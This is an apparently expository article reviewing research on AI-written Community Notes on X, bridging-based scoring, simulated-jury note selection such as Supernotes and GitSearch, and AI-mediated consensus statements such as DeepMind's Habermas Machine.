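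Raters complain less about bias in AI notes than in human ones. In R Street's data, which cover all AI note writers, raters who marked a note unhelpful called it argumentative or biased 21.2% of the time for AI notes and 33.3% for human notes. They cited opinion or speculation 28.4% of the time for AI notes and 39.2% for human notes. The AI and human writers covered different posts, but Li and Bakker found a similar pattern when they compared notes on the same posts.

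Raters complained about missing key points almost as often for AI notes (46.3%) as for human notes (49.3%). AI writers seem to have a clear advantage in tone but hardly any in choosing facts, at least judging by the omissions raters notice.

The scoring rule may also change how people write. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* compares 8,805 notes from the months before and after 28 February 2022, when the bridging algorithm replaced the majority rule. After the change, the estimated positions of notes and contributors were less sharply divided into two camps, including among contributors active in both periods. But the positions are estimated from ratings, so the shift could reflect less partisan rating as well as less partisan writing. The platform and its user base were also changing at the time. Ten independent evaluators scored a sample of the later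 notes higher on average than earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

AI note writers can adapt much faster than human ones. The Community Writer checks each draft against its latest successes and failures, so it should soon stop using phrases that one side keeps rejecting.

### Sources that divide raters

AI writers cite a politically mixed set of outlets. Of the roughly 67,700 links in R Street's data, 1,020 led to Al Jazeera, 930 to the New York Times and 929 to Fox News. There could still be a slant despite these similar totals, for example if notes cited Fox News only for uncontroversial facts and other outlets for disputed ones.

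Raters respond to a note's choice of source. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes written up to January 2025. Links to professional fact-checkers appeared in 7% of Helpful notes and 1% of Not Helpful ones. In a sample of 20,000 heavily rated notes, those with a fact-checking link received more praise for good sources but also more complaints about missing or unreliable ones. Raters evidently disagree about fact-checkers, but notes that cite them still do better overall.

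Borenstein and colleagues also mention earlier research that found most sources cited in notes were trustworthy, left-leaning news outlets. Bridging removes this lean only to the extent that raters object to it, so the lean will remain in any such notes that both sides approve.

### Errors that both sides share

If both groups believe the same false claim, both can approve of a note that repeats it. The note then has a high intercept and a factor close to zero, as a true note would. The same can happen with a note that leaves out an important fact neither group knows.

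Such errors seem rare on at least one topic. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the Community Notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But those notes predate AI writers, and the topic has plenty of authoritative sources. Bots that share a model and search tools may also repeat the same mistake on many posts, whereas human writers' mistakes are scattered.

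Slant can also involve a disagreement that X's single viewpoint axis doesn't capture. Suppose a note assumes a health agency is right, and trust in that agency is unrelated to party. The viewpoint term can't account for the disagreement, so the note's intercept is close to a plain average of its ratings. If 80% of raters trust the agency, their ratings make up 80% of that average.

### Whose posts get notes

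A set of notes can lean one way politically even if every note in it has cross-group approval. For example, suppose each party has 100 misleading posts, all equally easy to correct, and a bot writes notes on 80 of one party's posts and 40 of the other's. If a tenth of the notes on each party's posts become Helpful, readers see eight corrections of one party and four of the other. Raters could have judged all twelve notes fairly without noticing the imbalance.

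An imbalance alone doesn't prove bias, because one party may post more misleading claims. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 English-language notes, written between January 2023 and June 2024, that classified posts as misleading. They inferred each post author's party mainly from the accounts that author was connected to, and used a language model for unclear cases. The counts in the first row below are calculated from the percentages they report.

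| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed notes | about 131,100 | about 87,200 | 1.50 |
| Share of proposed notes that became Helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The overall ratio of 2.3 is the product of the other two, so about half of the asymmetry (on a logarithmic scale) arises when people write notes and half when they rate them. When Renault and colleagues inferred party using only one of their two network-based methods, the ratio was 1.7 with one and 2.1 with the other. Republicans' share of the posts with Helpful notes was highest on health, at 81.9%, and lowest on the economy, at 63.7%. All of these notes predate AI note writers.

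#### More posts by Republicans

Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans receive more notes because they post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats still posted more than Republicans, although the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought the platform. The check is useful but incomplete, because it counts posts instead of views. Notes need raters, so widely seen posts are more likely to get a note rated Helpful.

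#### Biased writers

Contributors judge posts by political opponents more harshly, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review. If more of the writers were Democrats, this would lead to more proposed notes on Republican posts. But those notes succeeded more often than notes on Democratic posts, the opposite of what we would expect if many of them were merely partisan. Partisan targeting does produce many failures in individual cases. For example, people proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 became Helpful. Biased writers could explain some of the difference in proposed notes, but they don't readily explain the difference in success rates.

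#### Biased raters

Renault and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry "cannot be attributed to political bias on the part of raters", because a Helpful note requires agreement across viewpoints. This conclusion is too strong because the algorithm only partly corrects for a lopsided pool of raters, so a majority on one side would keep some of its influence.

Even a balanced pool of raters could favour corrections of one party if one side accepts corrections of its own posts more readily than the other does. Suppose each side approves 90% of accurate notes on its opponents' posts, but right-leaning raters approve 70% of accurate notes on Republican posts and left-leaning raters approve only 50% of those on Democratic posts. The average intercept is then 0.80 for notes on Republican posts and 0.70 for equally accurate notes on Democratic ones. These numbers are invented, and the real difference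 might run in the opposite direction, but the observed success rates don't rule out this bias.

What happens to notes after publication is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* follows 43,782 notes that X displayed, of which 30.2% later disappeared. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to disappear than notes on posts by right-leaning ones. Left-leaning raters may have objected more strongly once the notes were public, or those notes may have been weaker from the start.

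Raters also choose which notes to rate, and the algorithm does not directly correct for that choice. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters give 80% of the ratings. The most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest and repeatedly rate notes on the same authors' posts. In simulations, removing a small fraction of these raters substantially changed which notes appeared. A few dozen people can therefore affect which authors receive visible corrections.

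#### Unequal rates of misleading posts

Other evidence suggests that Republicans share more misinformation. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* examines links posted by politicians. According to one of the two databases of untrustworthy sites it uses, the share of Republicans' links leading to such sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the share for Democrats stayed below 1%. Earlier work cited in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that PolitiFact has rated Republican statements false at about three times the rate of Democratic ones.

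These studies rely on experts' judgments of sites and statements, and critics argue that such experts lean left. Community Notes relies on ordinary users from both sides but has the selection and rating problems described above. Since the methods have different weaknesses but find an asymmetry in the same direction, a real difference in how often each side posts misleading content probably explains a good part of it. But the ratio of 2.3 does not measure how much more often Republicans mislead, because it also depends on which posts people see, report and rate.

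The agreement requirement also skews which posts get corrected, regardless of the party they come from. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue that the system's design leaves too much polarising content without a note.

### Do AI writers target one party?

AI note writers inherit two opposing partisan patterns, one of which comes from feeds that depend on users' requests. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* cites earlier work finding that requesters disproportionately target Democrats' posts, while contributors more often annotate Republicans' posts. *Request a Note* found that even among requested posts, those by Republicans were more likely to receive a note. A bot that wrote notes on randomly selected posts from these feeds might therefore correct Democrats more often than human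 writers do.

The second pattern comes from the Community Writer's Notable Post Model, which learns from posts that received Helpful notes. If the split that Renault and colleagues found persists, most of its political examples are posts by Republicans. The inputs that Miller and colleagues list for the model include the post's text and the author's record of earlier notes, which can both indicate party even though party itself isn't listed. The author's record could also create a feedback loop, making people whose posts have received Helpful notes more likely to have further posts selected.

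The Notable Post Model discards about a quarter of the posts in the XXL feed that have a Helpful human note, reducing coverage of such posts from 73.4% to 55.8%. If the discarded posts came mainly from one party, ratings of the remaining notes would not reveal it.

No known study directly tests AI writers for partisan targeting. Miller and colleagues and R Street compare results by topic, and Li and Bakker compare them by topic and rater viewpoint. Li and Bakker find that the AI advantage fades among right-leaning raters, but this doesn't settle the question because it concerns how raters reacted to notes the bot had already written.

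A proper test would start with the posts in the feeds, before any bot had chosen which ones to write notes on. Researchers could infer the party of each post's author, have a politically balanced panel judge whether each post is misleading, and compare how often bots write notes on equally misleading and visible posts from each side. They could also show a bot pairs of invented posts that make the same kind of false claim about opposite parties. X has released the training code for the Notable Post Model, so outsiders could examine that stage separately from the models that write the notes.

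## How can a program search for a note that both sides will accept?

A program can write many versions of a note, predict how people with different viewpoints would rate each one, and keep the version with the best predicted bridging score. De, Bakker and colleagues built such a system in *Supernotes* (2024), which was published at the ACM Web Conference in 2025. The Community Writer uses a simpler method, in which ClaimOpinion gives each draft a single overall score without predicting individual raters.

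### From unresolved notes to a hundred drafts

Supernotes starts from notes that people have already proposed. In De and colleagues' data, X never displayed a note on 91% of the posts that had one proposed. The researchers suspected this was because some notes are too one-sided to win over the other camp, and because the relevant context is sometimes split across several notes.

One example is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note explained that he lacked the authority, citing the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans. Another began "He's not going to do it". A third reported that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote combined the first and third notes and left out the second's argumentative tone.

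The system uses only notes that call the post misleading and still need more ratings. It gives GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the post and a random subset of these notes with their ratings and tags. The model must combine them into one note that would convince a diverse set of raters. The system generates 100 candidates for each post by changing the subset and order of the notes and using settings that make the output more varied.

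Filters then remove candidates that break the guidelines. A candidate can have at most 280 characters, not counting links, and can only include links that appear in the original notes. A language model also checks that the wording is neutral and free of opinion and speculation. Broken or invented links were the most common fault and eliminated 8% of candidates. None of the filters compares the text with its sources, so a false claim in a proposed note can end up in the Supernote.

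### Predicting the ratings

The next step is to predict how a given rater would judge a candidate note. De and colleagues trained a neural network to do this on 2.1 million real ratings, instead of prompting a language model to imitate a partisan. The network's inputs are 512 numbers representing the post's text, 512 representing the note, and the rater's factor and intercept. It outputs the probabilities that the rater would choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

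The system draws a rating at random according to these probabilities. Always taking the most likely rating would exaggerate support. If each of ten raters has a 60% chance of choosing "helpful" over "not helpful", that method would produce ten "helpful" ratings, while random draws would produce about six.

For each candidate, the system predicts the ratings of a jury, a random sample of Community Notes raters. It then calculates the note intercept that X's algorithm would infer from those ratings. The jurors' own parameters are already known from their past ratings, so only the candidate's intercept and factor remain to be found. If J is the jury, C is the set of candidates that passed the filters, and r̂_uc is juror u's predicted rating of candidate c, the rule is

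i_c, f_c = the values that minimise Σ (r̂_uc − μ − i_u − i_c − f_u · f_c)², summed over all u in J

chosen note = the c in C with the largest i_c

For each candidate note, this amounts to plotting every juror's rating, adjusted for leniency, against their rater factor and drawing the best-fitting straight line. The line's height where the rater factor is zero is the predicted approval of a politically neutral rater, and the candidate with the greatest height there wins.

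### A jury of four

Suppose a jury with two members on the left (rater factor −1) and two on the right (+1) rates three candidate notes, P, Q and R. The ratings below are averages over many random draws, with μ and the rater intercepts set to zero.

| Candidate | Left juror 1 | Left juror 2 | Right juror 1 | Right juror 2 | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.575 |
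| Q | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.600 |

Q wins, although each side has another candidate that it likes better.

Now suppose all four jurors come from the left and rate like the two left jurors in the table. They have the same rater factor, so the formula has no unique solution. X's penalties would assign only about a sixth of the approval to the intercept, as with any one-sided support. The intercepts would then be 0.15 for P, 0.12 for Q and 0.06 for R, and the system would choose P, the left's favourite. With a jury drawn only from the right, it would choose R for the same reason.

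A jury that merely leans to one side does less damage. With three left jurors and one right juror, a plain average of the ratings would put P ahead of Q, at 0.74 to 0.69. The fitted intercepts would still be 0.575 for P and 0.675 for Q, because each side has the same weight whatever its size. But the only right juror's rating in any one draw is 0, 0.5 or 1, so an unlucky draw could easily change the winner. A jury therefore needs enough members on both sides, though not necessarily equal numbers.

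### Who should sit on the jury?

The idea of a simulated jury comes from content moderation. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier for toxic comments that predicts how each individual annotator would label a comment. The user decides which groups sit on the jury and how many seats each gets. When 18 online community moderators chose juries, they gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their representation in the original dataset. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications, so jury selection matters even if the prediction model stays the same.

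Supernotes picks its jury at random, giving every rater in the Community Notes data the same probability of selection. This produces a different group from the one that would rate the note on X, where a small and unusually polarised minority gives most of the ratings. In the June 2026 data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, only the roughly 600,000 raters with at least 50 ratings split into two political camps. The other 470,000 or so had shorter histories, so a random jury will include many people who look neutral mainly because the algorithm has little data on them.

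De and colleagues mention two alternatives. Jury selection could favour people who are likely to rate the note, which would better predict how the note fares on X. For sensitive political posts, the jury could instead be more polarised, which would be a stricter test of whether the note can win over committed partisans.

Neither would help with disagreements that the rater factor doesn't capture. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions on two axes without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on these topics. For COVID, the second axis reduced the prediction error by 0.064 and the first by 0.049. For Ukraine, the reductions were 0.070 and 0.031. The Supernotes network represents each rater only by their position on X's single axis and their leniency, so it could pick a jury with a wide range of political views and still miss a major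 split over a vaccine note.

### Can the system recognise a better note?

De and colleagues first tested the network on ratings from a later period than its training data. It reached an AUC of 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the simpler models they tried, a random forest reached 0.78 and logistic regression 0.71. Some of the network's accuracy probably comes from information about how lenient each rater is. That information helps predict ratings but doesn't help choose between candidate notes, because a lenient rater is lenient toward all of them.

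In a second test, closer to the real task, the simulated jury had to pick the note on a post that X's algorithm had scored highest. It succeeded 70% of the time, 1.94 times as often as guessing would. The success rate was 76% on posts with two notes, 73% with three and 49% with more than three. Different people wrote these notes, and different people often make different points. A hundred candidates from one language model resemble each other much more, so choosing among them is presumably harder.

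#### Against the best existing note

For the main experiment, De and colleagues recruited 42 English-speaking adults in the US, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100 and compared two unlabelled notes on each post. One was a Supernote and the other was the human note with the highest score one hour after the post's third note appeared. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On X's scale from 0 to 1, they gave the Supernotes an average rating of 0.76 and the human notes 0.58.

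The participants also rated ten notes on US politics that had sharply divided X's raters. De and colleagues used these ratings to estimate each participant's rater factor, which let them run X's algorithm on the results. The Supernotes had an average intercept of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the human notes, so the preference for Supernotes did not come from only one side.

However, the posts were favourable to the system. A post entered the pool only if the simulated jury scored the Supernote above the best human note and above 0.40, X's threshold for Helpful status. The pool also excluded any post on which a human note had already become Helpful, and the human notes had little time to improve. The 75.2% therefore applies only to posts on which the system had predicted a win, and even there the average score from real people was below the threshold. This may be because each note had only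 about five ratings, which pulls scores down, and because predictions selected for being high tend to be too high.

#### Against an unselected summary

A Supernote can beat a human note just because it combines information from several notes. To test whether the selection step adds anything, De and colleagues compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates for the same posts. The same language model wrote both texts from the same pool of notes. Twenty new participants each judged 20 of 40 posts, and they preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time.

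This result isolates the value of scoring and filtering. Since the filters removed few candidates, most of the benefit probably comes from the jury. Preferences of 75.2% and 61.5% correspond to odds of 3.0 and 1.6. If the odds multiply, as in standard models of paired comparisons, an unselected summary would beat the best human note with odds of about 3.0/1.6, or 1.9, which is 65% of the time. Combining the notes would then account for somewhat more of the improvement than selecting the best combination. The two experiments used different participants and sets of posts, so this is only a rough estimate.

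The jury could help by selecting better wording or a better subset of notes to summarise. When both texts drew on the same notes, participants preferred the Supernote 59.1% of the time, but the margin of error reaches down to 50%. This is weak evidence that selection improves the wording itself.

The experiment also can't show that the bridging formula was responsible. Choosing the candidate with the highest plain average of predicted ratings might have worked just as well, since a clear, well-sourced note appeals to most people on both sides. Comparing the two rules, with separate results for left-leaning and right-leaning participants, would test this.

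De and colleagues tested Supernotes only on recruited participants, not on X, as Miller and colleagues also point out. The participants were paid to read both notes and didn't know that AI had written one of them. On X, the AI-written note would be labeled as such, and volunteers would have to choose to rate it.

### Better drafts or better research?

Supernotes does no research of its own, so if nobody has found the decisive source, none of the 100 candidate notes will cite it, and selecting among them can't add it. Supernotes also can't write anything for a post that has no notes.

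In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the research instead. Their system, GitSearch, first lists gaps in the post and any existing notes, such as vague references or unsupported claims. It then searches the web to fill those gaps and writes a note using only what it found. For example, one post accused Democrats of voting to publish child abuse material but didn't name the bill. GitSearch identified the bill as the Epstein Files Transparency Act and found that its text explicitly prohibits releasing such material.

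GitSearch produced notes for 99% of 488 test posts about US politics, while only 54% of the posts had existing notes to summarise. In a comparison on 100 posts, evaluators preferred GitSearch's notes 59% of the time to notes the same model wrote using an ordinary web search. This is the fairest test of the method because both versions had the same search budget. The evaluators also preferred GitSearch's notes to human-written Helpful notes 69% of the time, mainly because GitSearch's notes gave more context. However, GitSearch searched after the events, when more evidence was online than the human writers had.

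GitSearch also beat Supernotes-Lite in 81% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence about the full Supernotes system, because Supernotes-Lite summarises existing notes without generating a large pool of candidates or scoring them with a jury. The study also had only two evaluators, both with research experience, so it can't show whether people who usually disagree would approve of the notes.

A system could combine better research with better selection, since they solve different problems. It would then use the simulated jury to choose among drafts that already contain the missing evidence. It might still reject the most informative draft, because a jury trained on past ratings will predict low approval for any fact that one side tends to resist.

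## Can a model write a statement that a divided group endorses?

Supernotes generates many drafts and keeps the one with the best predicted ratings. Michiel Bakker, one of its designers, had earlier helped develop a similar method for writing consensus statements on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. A consensus statement succeeds if the members of a divided group endorse it, whereas a Community Note corrects a claim and so can be right or wrong. The group's members usually have no rating history from which an algorithm could learn a rater factor, so the method predicts each person's reaction from a paragraph they have written.

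### Sixteen drafts and a prediction for each member

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built at the AI lab DeepMind. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five. Each member wrote a short opinion on a political question. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then generated 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions.

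A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate. It saw the question, the candidate and that member's opinion, so it gave a separate score for every person. An aggregation rule combined the scores, and the group rated the winning candidate from 1 to 7. The rules came from a single family. If u_1 to u_n are the predicted levels of agreement,

W = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

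where α sets how much inequality counts against a draft. At α = 0, W is the average. As α approaches 1, it ranks drafts in the same order as the product, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the minimum.

In tests with real groups, the choice of rule did not reliably change the average rating or the least satisfied member's rating. The 16 drafts may have been too similar for the rules to select different ones often.

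Groups preferred the system's statements to those from an ordinary prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. Most of that gain seems to come from fine-tuning on statements that earlier groups had rated highly. In a regression on agreement ratings, fine-tuning added 0.40 in log-odds, while choosing the best of 16 drafts added only 0.12. Members started out on different sides of about half of the questions. In 40.8% of those cases, the system wrote at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

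The researchers also withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling the group. On a seven-point scale, the excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the others did, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. The system therefore responds to what people write. But the gap is small, perhaps because another member had made a similar point or because the statements were widely acceptable anyway. Either way, a member's endorsement is weak evidence that the statement took that member's opinion into account.

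### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next system added a vote and a round of revision. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
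2. A fine-tuned Chinchilla writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several finalists.
5. The members rank the finalists, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings. (There are four finalists, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).)
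6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write new candidates, and the members rank a new set of finalists.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members never talk to each other. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, because the mediator meets each side separately.

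The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other head to head wins. If the results form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest win. Near-copies of a draft can't split the vote under this method, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. Using rankings also removes a weakness of the 2022 rules. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding up scores may reward members who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a draft.

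This vote is not a bridging score, however. Suppose a group has three members on one side and two on the other, with the following levels of agreement:

| Statement | Side with three members | Side with two members | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

If all the members rank the statements according to these numbers, P beats both Q and R by three votes to two. The Schulze method therefore chooses P, although the smaller side rejects it. A score that weights both sides equally would choose Q. If one member of the larger side preferred Q to P, Q would win the vote too. The Schulze method therefore protects a minority only if some of the majority prefer a broader statement, or if no candidate is as one-sided as P. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) makes the related criticism that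 minorities influenced the Habermas Machine's statements only on average across the experiments. The paper looks for a voting rule that would protect a coalition of, say, 30% of the members.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each group act as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

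This experiment had no critiques, so it compared first drafts by a trained model with first drafts by briefly trained amateur mediators. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words on average compared with 105, but participants still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view. Participants may therefore have preferred the AI's statements more for their writing than for their balance.

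The critiques helped. In three experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may value a text more after working on it, so in a further experiment all 245 participants wrote critiques, but the system wrote some of the revisions without using the critiques. Groups ranked the revisions that used them higher. This is better evidence that human feedback can improve an AI draft than the data on X's Collaborative Notes, which lack this kind of comparison.

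### Did the groups become less divided?

Before and after each session, participants stated their position on the questions themselves, such as whether taxes are too high. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the shares of members on each side. A group that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60.

Group agreement rose by 6 to 9 points in the three main experiments. In a group of five, one member joining the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants' own reports also suggest modest changes. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%.

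In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and group agreement did not change. This suggests that the mediated process did more than expose people to other views. But members of these groups didn't discuss the opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that the Habermas Machine reduces division more than a conversation would. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence when groups had preferred a human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

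### The weight of minority views

The researchers estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority by converting opinions and statements into numbers that represent their positions on the question. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because minority members had more to criticise in the first statements. The measure is rough, since the positions it assigned to opinions accounted for only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

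Members' views tended to move toward the majority instead. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore gain influence over the wording while losing support for its position.

Giving the minority's arguments more room may also leave a group's decision unchanged. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups an AI posted counterarguments to the emerging majority view, and in others it passed on messages from the junior member. The final decisions followed the seniors' preferences in 80% of cases across all conditions, including the one without AI. The seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from an AI. The Habermas Machine's participants are anonymous equals, which removes the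 obstacle of seniority during the exercise but not in an organisation that later has to act on the result.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Tessler and colleagues also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and used the same procedure on nine questions. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and group agreement rose again.

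Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of them. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and net-zero emissions were less certain, and views on Brexit did not change.

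The exercise lacked the expert testimony and fact-finding of a real citizens' assembly, and the Habermas Machine does no fact-checking of its own.

### Later experiments and systems

Two experiments from 2026 tested related tools on groups whose members did talk to each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 people discussed issues in groups of three. Some first reflected on their views with an AI, some completed a fixed reflection exercise, and the rest had no preparation. During the discussion, the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points after AI-guided reflection, 0.45 after the fixed exercise and 0.37 with no preparation. Each reduction is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the three differ from each other. Ordinary discussion brought people closer without any AI, which also supports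 the doubt about the Habermas Machine's control group.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, although participants liked having it. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two styles of AI facilitation. The AI in this study joined a live conversation instead of drafting a statement, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier findings.

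The method in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) weighs group members' interests as it writes each word, instead of choosing among finished drafts. The paper scores a statement by how well it fits the opinion of the worst-off member. A language model prompted with that member's opinion estimates the fit, and no people rated the statements. On this measure, a method like the Habermas Machine's did not clearly improve when it had more candidates to choose from.

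The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of up to five. For a town of 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results. People could inspect the statement at every level. But if a 30% minority is spread evenly across the tables, and each table's statement leans toward the majority, the next level will start from 100 statements with the same lean.

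People still have to read, write and come back for each round, which also limits scale. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates these tasks to AI representatives. This saves participants' time, but the representatives' approval may differ from that of the people they stand for.

### Common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used bridging scores during a war. From April to July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society organisations. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, and then about 120 people from the three groups held a joint one.

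Participants answered open questions in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on a sample of each other's answers, and software estimated the missing votes. The team then selected answers using the minimum rule, applied across demographic groups, and the Community Notes model, where they looked for a high intercept and a factor near zero. They used both methods since the minimum rule can reject a good answer because of one mistaken prediction about one small group.

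GPT-4 condensed the selected answers into short statements that kept the participants' own words. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the drafts, and then all participants voted. This final vote included no predictions. The table gives the results for five demands to world leaders.

| Demand | Agreement in the least favourable group | Priority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
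| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| International fund for a long-term solution | 93% | 3 |
| Civil society's inclusion in peace talks | 94% | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |

The demands had almost the same agreement rates, but participants did not give them equal priority. A demand scored one point when a participant ranked it first, half a point when ranked second and less for lower places. With each group weighted equally, the ceasefire demand averaged 0.88 points, so at least about three-quarters of participants must have ranked it first. A bridging score alone would not have captured this difference and would have put civil society's inclusion at the top.

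Five further statements, addressed to people in the region, also won at least 84% agreement in every group, with the lowest figure for ending the occupation and settlement expansion. The ceasefire demand was concrete, although Konya and colleagues warn that bridging measures tend to favour abstract or harmless statements because these are easier to agree on.

All the participants were peacebuilders who chose to take part, so the results don't represent Israelis and Palestinians in general. The study also didn't compare the process with one that didn't use AI. The clearest benefit of the language model was speed, since drafting took hours instead of the months that negotiation can take.

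### Does shared wording hide disagreement?

A randomly chosen example from Bakker and colleagues illustrates this objection. Three people were asked whether speed limits should be lowered. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another accepted the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced further. The third was mostly content with the current limits. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about driving too fast. Its statement didn't propose lowering any limits, although two of the three members wanted some lowered.

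Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the necessary outcome of a discussion. Its design gives a group no way to conclude that its positions are irreconcilable, and members can't question or defend each other's reasons. Habermas valued people's openness to agreement while they argue, and he called consensus unattainable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar criticism by Volpe. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

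Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a range of views, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of where the group stands. Their data support this. In the first experiment, members tended to endorse the statements, but more than 60% of groups were still not unanimous on the underlying question after the discussion. It would therefore be misleading to present endorsement of a statement as agreement on a policy. Members can also give a statement low ratings, so organisers can report a failure to agree if they choose to.

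The lack of discussion is harder to defend. In the peacebuilding project, Israeli participants named "the justification for the attack on October 7" as a line that the other side must not cross. When facilitators from both sides reviewed this, some worried it would forbid any explanation of why the attack happened. They talked it through and agreed that the line covered claims that the attack was morally right, but not accounts of its causes. A private vote on the original wording could have recorded agreement or disagreement without showing that people understood it differently.

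### Does the statement reflect opinions or change them?

Members' positions changed, so the statements may have persuaded people as well as represented them. Persuasion is not necessarily a problem, because a statement can pass on a good argument from another member. It becomes a problem if the model or its operator determines the direction in which positions change.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups in the citizens' assembly moved further toward a position when more of their statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15), but the estimate was positive, so a modest effect remains possible. The test also can't detect a statement that persuades through its tone or choice of reasons without leaning to one side.

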